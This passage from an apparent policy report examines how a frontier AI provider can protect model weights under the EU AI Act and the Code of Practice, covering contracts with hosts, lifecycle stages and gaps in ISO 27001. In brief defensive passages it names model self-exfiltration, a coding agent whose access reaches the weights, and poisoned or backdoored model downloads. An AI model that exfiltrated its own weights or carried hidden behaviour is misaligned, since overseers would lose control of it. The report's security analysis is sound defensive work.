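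The Code's recitals favour a strict approach. They state that appropriate measures will often require "at least the state of the art", unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out the risk. They also call for proportionality, so the answer can differ between machines:

- **On the provider's own servers,** with few administrators and strong physical security, other controls may be enough to stop OC3 attackers, as RAND's SL3 benchmark assumes.
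- **On a marketplace's servers,** confidential computing is normally appropriate. Another company's administrators control the machines, suitable products exist, and the loss of speed can be small.
- **On a rented training cluster,** the provider has a better case for waiting, because nobody has shown that the technology works at an acceptable speed across many servers. In the meantime it should rent whole servers that no other customer uses and keep the host's administrators out of their operating systems.

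*AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda that ranks confidential computing fourth in importance, says a complete confidential computing system must protect prompts on the way in, model weights in GPU memory and answers on the way out.

### What the contract has to add

The provider has to obtain the remaining protection by contract.

The provider's contract with the host should let the provider or an independent auditor carry out the site inspections the Code requires, and let the provider's testers attack the rented systems without breaking the host's rules. It should also let the provider give the host's evidence to the AI Office, which an ordinary confidentiality clause could prevent.

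The Code's background checks extend to contractors who could reach the weights, including some of the host's staff. Confidential computing reduces their number, since an administrator who sees only encrypted memory cannot read the weights. The host can confirm that each person passed a check without disclosing what the check found, which may be easier to reconcile with privacy law.

The contract should name the buildings where the weights may be stored and forbid the host from moving the weights or their backups without written approval. The key service can enforce part of this rule using a list of processor identifiers for each building.

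**Breach notice.** The Code gives signatories five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach after they become aware that their model was involved. A host that is slow to tell the provider about a breach would not use up those five days, since they start only when the provider becomes aware, but the delay would give a thief time to copy the whole model. The example provider should require the host to telephone within four hours of first suspecting a breach, and the host should preserve its logs.

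**Subcontractors.** A cloud company may rent its building from another firm and send faulty parts to the manufacturer. The draft standard by Thiergart and colleagues makes suppliers pass security requirements down to their own contractors. The provider should demand this of its suppliers and should have the right to reject a new subcontractor.

The provider's duty to protect the weights continues after a lease ends if the host still has a copy. The host should destroy faulty disks on site and confirm in writing which disks and backups it has erased. The provider should then destroy the encryption keys to protect any encrypted copy the host has missed.

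A large cloud company may refuse some of these terms, particularly inspections, because many other customers could demand the same. The provider can accept a substitute that provides equivalent evidence, such as an independent auditor's report on the same building. If the host refuses a term the Security Goal depends on and offers no substitute, the provider needs a different host.

### What a cloud certificate can prove

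Certification can replace some of the provider's own checks, because an auditor has already examined the host's locks, staff procedures and software updates. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, has drafted a European certification scheme for cloud services called EUCS. There are also national schemes, such as SecNumCloud from France's cybersecurity agency.

Neither scheme gives a presumption of conformity with Article 55, because only a harmonised standard can do that. A certificate is evidence about the host, and its value depends on the details. The provider should read the full audit report and check that:

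- the scheme is in force and the host's certificate is still valid, since following a draft is not certification
- the certificate covers the GPU service and the buildings that the provider uses
- the auditor tested whether the controls worked over a period, and did not just read the policies
- the report explains any exceptions, and the host has corrected them.

Even a good certificate leaves gaps, because a general audit of a cloud service is unlikely to check whether a technician could spend an hour alone with an open server or whether the host could detect the theft of a 2-terabyte model. The audit also does not cover the provider's own mistakes, such as giving too many people access to the key service.

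### Dividing the work for the example provider

The table shows who does the practical work of meeting each of the six objectives in Appendix 4.2, both for the rented cluster and for the marketplace copy. "Host" means whichever company runs the machines. The table does not assign legal responsibility.

| Objective | Who does the work | Evidence the provider holds | Evidence the host holds |
|---|---|---|---|
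| Account for every stored copy | Both | Register of all copies, including backups and the marketplace copy | List of the servers, disks and backup systems it uses for the provider |
| Prevent copying to unmanaged devices | Both | Access rules, alerts and records of blocked transfers | Logs of its administrators' actions and of any storage device they connected |
| Protect weights in transit and storage | Provider | Encryption settings and key service logs | Records that the security hardware in its servers is genuine and working |
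| Protect weights in temporary storage | Both | Settings that stop the operating system from writing memory to disk | Confirmation that it does not save copies of running virtual machines |
| Protect weights during use | Both | Approved fingerprints, attestation reports and refused key requests; reasons for any machine without confidential computing | Processor identifiers and records of security updates |
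| Prevent unauthorised physical access | Host | Contract terms and reports of its own or an auditor's inspections | Entry logs, staff checks, inspection records and camera footage |

If the marketplace's operator runs the key service, it can approve its own software and release the key to itself, so attestation gives the provider little assurance. The example provider should keep control of the key service and the list of approved fingerprints, even though its staff must then approve each of the marketplace's software updates before the model can run there.

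## Adjusting protection from the first checkpoint to release or deletion

The example provider will have weights worth stealing months before it starts selling a product, and it may keep them long after it stops. Its controls therefore need a start date and an end date, but the AI Act is unclear about both.

### When the lifecycle begins

Recital 115 calls for protection "if appropriate, along the entire model lifecycle". Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), the lifecycle begins with the large pre-training run, which builds a model's general abilities, even if smaller experimental runs may come first. Anything the provider later develops from the large run is part of the same model.

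The obligations can start slightly later than the lifecycle, because they apply only once the model crosses the 10^25 threshold or otherwise qualifies as a systemic-risk model. Suppose the example provider trains on 15 trillion tokens over 100 days. The whole run takes about 9 × 10^25 operations, so the model crosses the threshold around day 11. Checkpoints from the first ten days would fall outside the duty, but this helps the provider little, because it has to notify the Commission before the run anyway and can't easily rebuild its storage on day 11.

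The guidelines don't bind providers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission will base its enforcement on the guidelines.

### Whether Article 2(8) excludes unreleased models

The main obstacle to the Commission's reading is Article 2(8), which excludes from the Act "any research, testing or development activity" on AI models before the provider places them on the market or puts them into service. The definition of a general-purpose model has a similar exception, and recital 25 confirms that the exclusion extends to research aimed at a product. Apollo Research, which studies AI risks, concludes in a summary on its website that pre-training and post-training (the later training that shapes a model's behaviour) both fall outside the Act. The underlying legal memorandum, *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025), is more cautious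 and considers it unclear whether the exclusion covers all of these activities or only some.

There are several arguments on the other side:

- Article 55(1)(b) requires providers to address risks from a model's development, which mostly happens before release.
- Providers may have to notify the Commission before training ends. That would be an odd requirement if the Act had no interest in the model until launch, though it also gives the Commission time to prepare.
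- Article 2(8) excludes activities, and guarding a stored file is arguably not research, testing or development. This argument works better for an archive of checkpoints than for a training run in progress.

Recent statements point the same way but are inconclusive. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can evaluate models before release. According to Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026), Commissioner Henna Virkkunen has also said that the Act's rules cover the life cycle of models. Neither account addresses Article 2(8).

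If a thief took a half-trained model that the provider had never released or used, the provider would probably have the better legal argument, because Article 2(8) is binding and a recital can't override it. But the exclusion covers only work done before a model is placed on the market. If every version from one large training run is the same model, as the Commission maintains, then the first release places that model on the market, and the exclusion doesn't cover later work on it. The example provider could rely on Article 2(8) for its first unreleased checkpoints, but hardly for an experimental version it makes a month after launch.

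Signatories' commitments under the Code cover development before a model reaches the market. The Code's first recital includes this period, and Measure 4.2 lets signatories continue development only while the risks are acceptable. However, the fines in Article 101 are for infringing the Act. A signatory that lost a checkpoint during a period the Act excludes would have broken its commitment without necessarily infringing the Act.

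### Models used only inside the company

Companies often use a model themselves before they sell it. Pistillo gives the example of GPT-4, which was available inside OpenAI for six months before its public release.

The argument against applying the Act to internal use rests on Article 2(1)(a). It covers AI systems that a provider places on the market or puts into service, but for general-purpose models it refers only to placing on the market. Pistillo's most persuasive answer has three steps. First, a model usually needs an interface, tools and permissions to be useful inside a company, and these make it part of an AI system. Second, supplying a system for the provider's "own use in the Union" counts as putting it into service. Third, under recital 97, a model that the provider has built into its own system counts as placed on the market once that system is in service. An internal coding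 assistant could therefore bring its underlying model under Article 55 long before the model reaches any customer.

The same recital limits this argument, because the obligations do not apply to purely internal processes that are not essential to providing a product or service to third parties and don't affect people's rights. This exclusion probably covers a tool that summarises staff meetings, but probably not an agent that maintains the company's public service. An agent that helps to train the next model is a borderline case. A company that uses the model only outside the EU also has a better case for exclusion.

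Article 2(6) also exempts models that a company develops and uses solely for scientific research. Pistillo separates science from product development by the scale and purpose of the work, a test he borrows from REACH, the EU's chemicals regulation. Under that test, a small model built to study how deception arises would be exempt, while a general model that speeds up the company's training runs would not. He acknowledges that scale is an uncertain guide, since some pure science, such as the work at CERN, is enormous.

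Pistillo considers the whole question open. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, warns companies not to assume that a model is out of scope because it stays in-house. The example provider should assume the duty starts no later than its first internal use of the model. By then many more people can access the model, so it needs the protection whatever a court might decide.

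### What staging allows at each stage

Measure 6.2 lets signatories introduce their security measures in stages "in line with the increase in model capabilities", so a launch date alone is no reason to change them.

| Stage | What is exposed | Who could reach it | How far staging applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Many checkpoints of growing ability | Training engineers and the cluster's technicians | Protection can rise with ability, if the next step is ready in time |
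| Post-training | Specialised and compressed copies | More research teams | A variant starts at the base model's level and drops only if tests show it is weaker |
| Versions without safeguards | Dangerous abilities, ready to use | Safety testers | Full protection from the day the version exists |
| Outside evaluation | Unreleased versions and their internal workings | Evaluators' staff and computers | Security can vary with the version and the depth of access |
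| Internal use | The model, and whatever its agents can open | Many employees, and the model itself | Controls tighten before each new permission |
| Public service | Copies at every serving site | Hosts' staff; customers, through the interface | No reduction at launch; new tools may require more |
| Retirement | Archives and forgotten backups | Storage administrators | No reduction merely because sales have ended |

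Staging protection helps most during training, because the first checkpoints have few capabilities. The Code already requires lighter evaluations at trigger points that the signatory chooses, such as amounts of training compute. The example provider could test its model after every 10^25 operations, or about every 11 days, and stop training if the results showed that the model needed security the provider did not yet have. If a control takes longer than 100 days to build, the provider would still have to start work on it before the run begins.

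The number of copies also matters. If the provider saves a checkpoint every six hours, it will have 400 by the end of the run, totalling 800 terabytes of weights. Keeping one in ten and deleting the rest would leave 40 to protect.

After training, the provider may also let customers fine-tune the model (train it further on their own examples) through its interface. The Commission's guidelines suggest that control of the weights is an important factor in deciding who made the modification. Because these customers never receive the weights, the example provider should list and protect the fine-tuned versions as its own.

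For internal use, changes in a model's access, as well as its ability, should trigger a review of its protection. A model that drafts emails may need no new controls. But before the same model gets permission to change the training code or manage servers, the provider should check whether that permission could give access to the weights or the systems that protect them.

### Giving outside evaluators access

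Under Appendix 3.5 of the Code, signatories have independent external evaluators test a new model unless it is similar to or safer than one that has already met the Code's conditions, or an early search finds no qualified evaluator. Good testing needs deep access, so, as appropriate, evaluators receive a version with few safeguards and can see the model's internal activity, its raw scores for each possible next word, and its gradients, which show how changing each weight would change the result.

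Gradients create a problem for the output limits discussed earlier. A full gradient contains one number for every weight, so at two bytes per number, one gradient for the example provider's model takes up 2 terabytes. An alarm set to allow exports of that size will also miss a theft of the weights. The provider should let evaluators run their calculations on its own machines and export only the results.

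The Code also allows evaluators to access the model at their own premises, which would place the weights with an organisation that may have a few dozen staff and no defences against a crime syndicate. Evaluators must have suitable information security, but the example provider's goal of stopping OC3 attackers applies to every copy of the weights. The provider should therefore send weights only to a site that meets the same goal.

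Three further rules affect the arrangement:

- **Background checks.** The checks on people who might reach unreleased parameters apply to evaluators too, because Appendix 3.5 expressly preserves them.
- **Time.** The Code considers at least 20 business days appropriate for most evaluations. The provider can have accounts expire at the end of the agreed period and extend them on request.
- **Logs.** Signatories may not undermine an evaluation by storing or analysing its inputs and outputs without the evaluator's express permission.

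The rule on logs protects honest testing, since a provider that could read the test questions might train its model to pass. The rule also hides some signs of theft, though the provider can still record who connected, when, and how much data left. For anything more, the contract could let a separate security team keep sealed logs and open them only after an alarm.

Security does not justify giving evaluators too little access. The provider has to describe evaluators' access in its Model Report, and Mondaq reports that the AI Office's first information requests covered external evaluations as well as security. After launch, Measure 3.5 also requires the provider to give an adequate number of evaluators free access to the most capable public version and to its counterpart with the fewest safeguards. The number of evaluators and the security measures may differ between the two, so the provider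 can offer the public version widely and keep the other on its own machines.

### Retirement and secure deletion

A signatory can stop monitoring a model's effects once it withdraws the model from the market, but Commitment 6 still requires protection for an archived model until the signatory securely deletes it.

The Code does not define secure deletion. The most sensible test is whether anyone could still recover the weights, so the commitment continues if even one readable backup survives. The example provider would have to apply the deletion steps it agreed with its hosts to every copy in its register, including any that an evaluator held.

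Signatories must keep a detailed description of the model's architecture for at least ten years after launch, even if they delete the weights sooner. The description can help an attacker if the model's successor has a similar design. The provider may also have good reasons to keep the weights, for example to investigate an old incident. It can then store one encrypted copy offline, with the keys elsewhere, which costs much less to defend than a model in daily use.

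### When a better open model lifts the commitment

Commitment 6 exempts a model that is inferior to at least one downloadable model, but the Code doesn't specify which capabilities to compare. A provider could point to an average score, but an average can hide the one ability that makes a theft dangerous. The Code is also to be interpreted in light of its purpose of assessing and reducing systemic risks. The comparison should therefore cover general ability, the ability to escape human control, and help with biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation.

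Appendix 2.2 offers a method, although the Code wrote it for a different exemption. It compares two models on benchmarks for general abilities and for each systemic risk, and calls for a wide safety margin where the evidence is uncertain. For Commitment 6, the provider should add three conditions:

- One downloadable model has to be better on every relevant measure. The provider can't use one open model for cyberattacks and another for biology.
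- A tie is not enough, because the closed model must be inferior.
- The test should measure what a thief could get from the weights after removing the safeguards and adding tools. A model that refuses to answer may still have the ability.

The length of the commitment then depends on how far open models lag behind closed ones. That lag changes with every release and differs between abilities, so the table uses three possible lags for a hypothetical closed model that stays on sale for 18 months without improving.

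| Time until one open model is better on every relevant measure | Months on sale under Commitment 6 | Months on sale outside it |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 3 | 15 |
| 6 months | 6 | 12 |
| 12 months | 12 | 6 |

The commitment can end only after open models have caught up with the closed model in every ability being compared. If an open model overtakes the closed one in general ability after four months but in cyberattacks only after ten, the commitment lasts at least ten months. It can also apply again if an upgrade puts the closed model back ahead. The example provider should repeat the comparison after each major open release and each upgrade to its own model.

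A leading provider that releases a better model every six months would always have at least one model under Commitment 6, even if open models took only six months to catch up. The exemption mainly lets the provider move older models to cheaper hosting, and only if the machines hosting them can't be used to reach the newer models.

The exemption makes less sense for tampering than for theft. If an intruder alters an old model that still has millions of users, a better free model does not help those users.

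Article 55 still binds the provider. A model does not automatically lose its systemic-risk classification when others overtake it, even though the Commission expects the standard for "most advanced" to rise over time. If the Commission designated the model, the provider can request a reassessment after six months. The guidelines describe no similar request for a model that entered the class by crossing the compute threshold and later fell behind. The provider of such a model can argue that less protection is now adequate, but it can't treat the duty as over. The example provider should keep its ordinary company security and its checks for tampering until it withdraws the model.

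### Publishing the weights

Even a provider that intends to publish its weights doesn't know whether it will until it has finished its evaluations. If they show that the model gives too much help with weapons, the provider may add safeguards, restrict access or cancel the release. A leak would remove those options, because nobody can recall files that thousands of people have copied. The example provider would therefore need full protection until it had formally found the risks of publication acceptable. A theft in the few days between that decision and the release would do much less harm.

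Publication ends Commitment 6 for the version that the provider releases. Several things still need protection:

- **The official copy.** An attacker who takes over the provider's download page could replace the weights with a version that has a hidden behaviour, or add malicious code to the software that loads them. The provider should sign its files and publish their digital fingerprints, so that users can check what they received.
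- **The provider's own service.** Many customers will use the model through its servers, where an intruder could alter the model or switch off its filters.
- **Unreleased versions and successors.** Releasing one version doesn't release a more capable one. An unpublished version without safeguards also deserves protection, although its value falls if others can easily remove the safeguards from the public copy.

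The first two fall mainly under Article 55, because Commitment 6 no longer applies to the published version. A poisoned official download is clearly a cyberattack under recital 115.

The Code ends the commitment when the parameters "are made publicly available", without saying by whom. Read literally, this wording would release a provider from its commitment if a thief posted the weights online. There may be little left to protect in the leaked version, but the leak does not excuse the failure that allowed it, and the provider's other versions remain covered.

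### Companies that modify a published model

A company that modifies an open model takes on the provider's duties only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicative threshold for such a change is a modification that uses a third of the original training compute. If the example provider published its model, another company would have to use about 3 × 10^25 operations to reach that threshold. Fine-tuning with 10^23 operations would use only about 1/300 of that amount.

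Even small modifications can materially change a model's capabilities. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) reports cases in which fine-tuning an open model did so quickly, with modest data and far less than a third of the compute. Under the compute test, a company could make a public model much better at cyberattacks and have no Article 55 duty to secure the modified model. The Commission currently expects few modifications to meet the test and may change its approach. Because the test is only indicative, the AI Office could already argue that such a company is a provider, although the company could cite the Commission's own threshold as a strong defence.

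A company that does become a provider by modifying a model must notify the Commission and meet the duties for systemic-risk models, including cybersecurity. The base model is already public, so only the modified weights need to be kept secret, until the company publishes them. If the company has signed the Code, it can't use the base model to claim the inferior-model exemption when its own version is more capable. To qualify, it would need to find another open model that is better than both.

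## Building on ISO/IEC 27001 certification

Most providers already have some security measures in place, because business customers often ask their suppliers for an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate. A company that sells access to a model may already have access rules, an incident process and a yearly security audit. The example provider can reuse much of this work to meet its cybersecurity duty under Article 55, as long as it knows which parts of that duty the certificate does not cover.

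### What the certificate attests

ISO/IEC 27001 is an international standard for information security management systems, published jointly by ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). Such a system is the documented cycle in which a company assesses its security risks, chooses controls, audits them and corrects what went wrong. According to ISO (2022), a company conforms to the standard when it has put in place a system to manage these risks.

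A company earns a certificate in five steps:

1. It defines a scope, meaning the products, teams and buildings that the system covers.
2. It assesses the risks within that scope, using its own criteria for which risks to accept.
3. It chooses controls and compares them with Annex A, a list of 93 controls at the back of the standard. The certification body DQS describes this comparison as one of the standard's core requirements.
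4. It writes a Statement of Applicability. For each Annex A control, as the training company PECB explains, the statement justifies including or excluding it and gives its implementation status.
5. A certification body audits the system. Certificates run for three years with a smaller audit each year, according to Salesforce's *ISO/IEC 27001:2022 Certificate* (2026).

According to IEC (2022), the company must meet every requirement in the main body of the standard, but it can leave out an Annex A control if it justifies doing so. Most of the annex's controls aren't technical. Kertos, which sells compliance software, counts 37 organisational controls, 34 technological ones, 14 for physical security and eight for staff. A companion standard, ISO/IEC 27002, gives guidance on each control.

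These steps don't require the company to name an attacker, and the auditor doesn't test whether one would fail. EY CertifyPoint's *Certificate* (2023) for Amazon Web Services states that its assessments rely on samples and give no assurance about the company's performance. Schellman's *Certificate of Registration* (2024) for Microsoft states that nobody should read it as a guarantee against breaches. A certificate is therefore weak evidence that a company can stop a crime syndicate, though a certified company may well be able to.

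### What the provider can reuse

Access control carries over most directly. Under Annex A, the provider already gives each person an identity, reviews access rights and restricts administrator accounts, so it mainly has to apply stricter settings to the model weights. Annex A's rules for locked areas and visitors are equally useful in any building the provider controls.

Annex A covers suppliers more fully than Appendices 4.1 to 4.4 of the Code, with five controls (5.19 to 5.23), including one for cloud services. The provider can add the contract terms for its rented cluster to its existing review process. Annex A also has a control for logging (8.15), which those appendices lack.

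The incident controls (5.24 to 5.28) cover incident response from planning to collecting evidence afterwards. The provider has to add the theft of model weights to the scenarios it plans for, and the AI Office to the bodies it notifies.

The audit routine may save the most work. The standard requires internal audits and management reviews, as well as a new risk assessment when the company plans a significant change. The example provider can treat each new model, jump in measured ability and new permission for an AI agent as a significant change. It can also review its Security Goal in the management review, if that review takes place every six months.

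### How Annex A compares with the Code

The table compares Annex A with the 18 objectives in Appendices 4.1 to 4.4, as reproduced by the Future of Life Institute. "Met" means that Annex A has a control with the same aim, so the provider only has to implement it at the level the Code requires. "Partly" means that a control covers the subject but omits something the objective depends on.

| Objective in the Code | Nearest Annex A controls | Result | What the provider has to add |
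|---|---|---|---|
| **4.1** Network access | 5.15–5.18, 8.5, 8.20–8.22 | Met | Multi-factor authentication, 802.1x and zero trust |
| **4.1** Social engineering | 6.3, 8.7, 8.23 | Partly | Email filtering |
| **4.1** Portable devices | 7.10, 8.7 | Met | Rules that software enforces |
| **4.1** Software flaws | 8.8, 8.19 | Met | Deadlines for updates |
| **4.2** Register of weight copies | 5.9 | Partly | An entry for every copy, device and location |
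| **4.2** Copying to unmanaged devices | 8.1, 8.3, 8.12 | Met | Alerts and blocks designed for weights |
| **4.2** Transport and storage | 5.14, 8.24 | Met | 256-bit encryption, with keys in secure hardware |
| **4.2** Temporary storage | 8.10, 8.24 | Partly | Decryption only into non-persistent memory |
| **4.2** Weights during use | None that protects running memory | Absent | Confidential computing or an equivalent |
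| **4.2** Physical access | 7.1–7.4, 7.6 | Met | Regular searches for people and devices |
| **4.3** Unnecessary interface access | 5.18, 8.2, 8.3 | Met | A review at least every six months |
| **4.3** Flaws in interfaces | 8.25, 8.28, 8.29 | Met | The same checks for research tools |
| **4.3** Exfiltration through interfaces | 8.12, 8.16 | Partly | Output limits or another way to harden interfaces |
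| **4.3** Number of people with freer access | 8.2 | Met | A maximum number |
| **4.4** Background checks | 6.1 | Met | Contractors who could reach the weights |
| **4.4** Insider-threat training | 6.3, 6.8 | Partly | Course material on insiders |
| **4.4** Self-exfiltration | None that treats a model as a threat | Absent | Sandboxes |
| **4.4** Sabotage of training and use | 8.3, 8.32 | Partly | Checks for tampered training data |

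Annex A of ISO/IEC 27001 meets ten of the objectives, partly meets six and omits two. The gaps are mostly in measures designed for model weights. Annex A is stricter than the objectives on background checks, because it covers everyone who joins the company and calls for continuing checks.

The register of copies fits naturally under control 5.9, which calls for an inventory of information and related assets. Open Security Architecture's *ISO/IEC 27002:2022*, which maps the standard to the American NIST catalogue, links 5.9 to NIST's control on recording where information is. But an auditor could accept a single line reading "model weights, owner: head of research", even if the company had 400 checkpoints on unlisted machines.

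Confidential computing does not appear in Annex A. Control 8.24 requires rules for cryptography and control 8.2 limits who can be an administrator, but neither stops an administrator of a running machine from reading its memory.

For **output limits**, the nearest control is 8.12 on data leakage prevention. ANSI's *ISO/IEC 27001:2013 & ISO/IEC 27001:2022 Comparison* counts it among the 11 new controls in the current edition. The software company Drata summarises it as preventive measures on every system, network and device that handles sensitive information. A company can do this with software that recognises confidential files, but a thief can defeat that software by disguising the weights. Control 8.16 adds monitoring for unusual behaviour. Neither control limits the total data leaving a server, so the example provider would have to add its limit of 20 gigabytes a year for researchers itself.

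Annex A does not cover **self-exfiltration** because its controls are designed for threats from people and malicious software. The controls for separating networks (8.22) and keeping development apart from live systems (8.31) help to build a sandbox, but a company could apply both and still give a coding agent an engineer's account.

The provider can close these gaps within its existing system. Annex A is a checklist, and companies may add their own controls. If the example provider includes the Code's measures in its Statement of Applicability, the certification body will look at those too.

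### Three ways a true certificate can mislead

**The scope can leave out the research cluster.** If the example provider's certificate covered "the development and operation of the model interface", customers would see a certified AI company, but the audit would not have included the rented cluster where the weights were trained. Schellman's *Bluescape ISO 27001 Certificate*, for instance, is expressly "limited to" the system supporting one collaboration product. The certificate Schellman issued to the software company OneTrust is more informative because it names research and development among the departments covered.

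Even a long list needs careful reading. Microsoft's 2024 certificate lists Azure OpenAI Service for the ordinary Azure cloud but not for Azure Government.

**The company may count only its own losses.** The standard leaves the criteria for accepting risk to the company. Suppose, using invented figures, that the example provider puts the chance of theft at 2% a year and its own loss at €300 million. A control that halves this chance would save it an average of €3 million a year, so if the control costs €5 million, the company has a sound commercial reason to reject it. If a theft would also do €10 billion of harm to the public, the control would prevent a further €100 million of expected harm each year. An auditor could accept either calculation, because both follow a documented method.

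Companies can include impact on the public in their risk criteria. In a submission to the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, OpenAI describes a risk framework aligned with ISO 27001 that considers the impact on users and the public. This is OpenAI's own description, and it doesn't show how much weight the company gives to the public. The example provider should use the same criteria for its ISO risk assessment as for deciding under the Code whether systemic risks are acceptable.

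**A provider can declare a control not applicable.** One that rents all its machines might exclude the controls for data-centre security because it has no data centre of its own. An auditor may find this reasonable, particularly if the host has its own certificate. But the provider is still responsible for that building's security under Article 55, and its statement of applicability would not cover who can enter it.

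Anyone relying on a certificate should therefore ask for the Statement of Applicability. Some companies publish theirs. *Statement of Applicability ISO 27001:2022* (2023), from the software company Visma Verzuim, records whether each control applies, the reason and the control's status.

### Reading the certificate and its annexes

Besides the scope and the exclusions, a reader should check the following:

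- **Dates and edition.** Certificates under the 2013 edition had to move to the 2022 edition by 31 October 2025, according to SureCloud (2026). Old copies stay online, including an Amazon certificate that expired that same day.
- **The certification body.** An accreditation body should have checked its competence. An unaccredited company can also print certificates.
- **Locations.** The annex should include the building that holds the weights. Amazon's lists its data-centre regions, so a customer can look for the one it rents.
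- **The version of the Statement of Applicability.** The certificate refers to one version, and a later one may have different exclusions.

The AI Office can also request the documents behind the certificate. ISO27001security, a website about the standards, lists 14 items of documentation that certification requires, including the scope, the risk assessment process and the treatment of risks, so a certified provider can't plausibly claim to have none of them.

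### What AI companies have certified

OpenAI publishes the most detail. According to its *Security & privacy* page, its ISO/IEC 27001 certificate covers the systems supporting its API (the interface for software developers), ChatGPT Enterprise and ChatGPT Edu. OpenAI's *Product compliance status* (2026), updated in July, adds Codex and the versions of ChatGPT for healthcare and teachers. Neither page mentions the research or training environment. That environment may be just as secure, or more so, but the published scope gives the AI Office no evidence about its security.

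OpenAI's *Trust Portal* loosely describes the company's products as "ISO 27001 certified", but certification to the standard applies to a management system. Schellman's *Certificate of Registration* for the telecoms company Lumen states that the certificate does not authorise anyone to label products.

Anthropic lists ISO/IEC 27001, ISO/IEC 42001 and SOC 2 in an article about its commercial products, such as Claude for Work and its API, but the article does not state what each one covers. Carahsoft's *TX RAMP Level 2 Certification Claude* (2026) describes the API as running in a "production environment" that a SOC 2 audit has assessed. Both documents give little information about the systems used for training.

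Amazon and Microsoft have signed the Code and host other companies' models. Their certificates cover many cloud services, so they are more useful to a provider renting those services than to someone assessing how either company protects its own unreleased weights. The Microsoft certificate described above expired in June 2026, so a customer should ask both companies for current certificates.

### What ISO/IEC 42001 and SOC 2 add

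ISO/IEC 42001 is a standard for managing AI within a company. Anthropic (2025) says its certified management system includes policies for building AI securely and ethically, testing and monitoring, information for users, and clear responsibilities. The standard also requires a company to assess how its AI systems could affect individuals and society, which is useful when its security assessment counts only commercial loss.

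ISO/IEC 42001 adds little on preventing theft, because it mainly covers how a company governs its AI. The two standards also need separate attention because their scopes can differ. OpenAI's ISO/IEC 42001 system covers its "AI products and models", whereas its ISO/IEC 27001 certificate covers services for business. A reader who saw both badges could wrongly conclude that an auditor had examined the security of every model. The public register may not clear this up, since the Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for Anthropic, PBC* (2025) names the standard but gives no scope.

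**SOC 2** is an accountant's report on a company's controls under criteria from the American accounting profession. A Type 1 report assesses the design of the controls on one date. A Type 2 report also assesses whether they worked over a period, describes the tests and lists any exceptions. It is therefore often more informative for the AI Office than an ISO certificate, which may be only a page or two of scope and addresses. OpenAI's latest SOC 2 report covers security, availability, confidentiality and privacy from July 2025 to June 2026.

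But the company chooses the controls that the accountant tests, and again nobody has to specify an attacker. The report can also exclude the cloud host and assume that the host's own controls work. The example provider should check its report for this exclusion, which could leave the whole rented cluster uncovered.

### Whether certification is enough

There is a strong case for accepting certification as a foundation, because advanced protections fail if a company can't handle ordinary security. Anthropic's *Frontier model security* recommends that nobody have lasting access to critical AI systems without a colleague's approval, and says that this depends on the full range of normal security practice. For example, a colleague's approval means little if the company doesn't know who has an account. Certification also means that an outside auditor has already examined these basics, which matters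 to a regulator with few staff.

Schuett and colleagues (2023), quoted in *Frontier model security*, likewise propose that AI developers comply with standards such as ISO/IEC 27001. They add that the standards "need to be tailored" to advanced AI.

Without that tailoring, certification is a poor test of adequacy. The provider sets the scope and decides which risks to accept, and the annex omits two of the Code's objectives. Audits are also too infrequent for this industry, since the example provider's 100-day training run could start and finish between two yearly visits. A provider can correct the scope and criteria and add the missing controls, but it would still have only an auditor's view that its system works as described. To find out whether a crime syndicate could steal the weights, it has to pay skilled people to attempt the theft.

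The AI Office should therefore accept a certificate as good evidence on the ten objectives marked "met", for systems within the certificate's scope. It should ask for separate evidence on the other eight, and for tests against the attackers in the Security Goal.

### The legal position

An ISO/IEC 27001 certificate gives no presumption of conformity with Article 55. The AI Act reserves that presumption for harmonised standards and, under Article 41(3), for common specifications, which are technical requirements that the Commission adopts itself. ISO/IEC 27001 is neither. BSI's *BS EN ISO/IEC 27001:2023+A1:2024* (2024) is headed "European Standard" because the European standards bodies adopted the international text, but adoption alone does not make it a harmonised standard under the Act. The draft prEN 18282 is a separate document.

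The certificate is still useful under the Code. According to one recital, signatories "may be able to rely on international standards to the extent they cover" the Code's provisions. The example provider can cite its certificate in its Model Report, along with the certificate's scope and exclusions. A provider that has not signed the Code can use the same evidence as part of its own case.

An ordinary certification audit probably does not count as the independent security review in Appendix 4.5. That review has to validate the effectiveness of the security measures, which certificates such as Amazon's expressly do not guarantee.

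Providers also need to be careful when they answer the AI Office, because the Act allows fines for misleading answers. If the Office asks how a provider protects its training cluster and the provider sends a certificate that covers only its chat service, the answer could be misleading even if the certificate is accurate.

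## Testing whether the draft European AI cybersecurity standard fits

An ISO/IEC 27001 certificate gives no presumption of conformity, so a provider may look instead to Europe's own draft standard, prEN 18282, "Cybersecurity specifications for AI Systems". The draft supports Article 15(5) of the Act, which sets a different duty for different products than Article 55(1)(d) does. Parts of the draft would improve the example provider's security plan, especially against poisoned data, but as a whole it fits poorly because it leaves out most of the ways to steal a model.

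### What Article 15(5) requires

Article 15(5) covers high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants. These systems must resist attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance. The article also names five kinds of attack that are specific to AI:

- **Data poisoning:** manipulating the data that trains the model.
- **Model poisoning:** manipulating ready-made components that the developer trains further.
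- **Evasion:** giving the system inputs designed to make it fail.
- **Confidentiality attacks:** for example, working out from a model's answers what was in its training data.
- **Model flaws:** exploiting weaknesses in the model itself.

Where appropriate, the company must have measures to "prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for" these attacks. The scope of CEN-CENELEC's draft standard, *Artificial intelligence* (2026), repeats this part of the article almost word for word.

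CEN and CENELEC are European standards bodies. A cybersecurity working group (WG 5) in their joint committee on AI (JTC 21) wrote the draft at the Commission's request.

### When the standard may appear

National standards bodies collected comments on the draft in a public enquiry from May to July 2026. DIN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) gives 15 July as the German deadline, and the Lithuanian Standards Board's *prEN 18282* gives 14 July. CEN-CENELEC does not appear to have announced the result of the enquiry vote. A catalogue entry, iTeh Standards' *prEN 18282*, lists 12 January 2027 as the forecast publication date.

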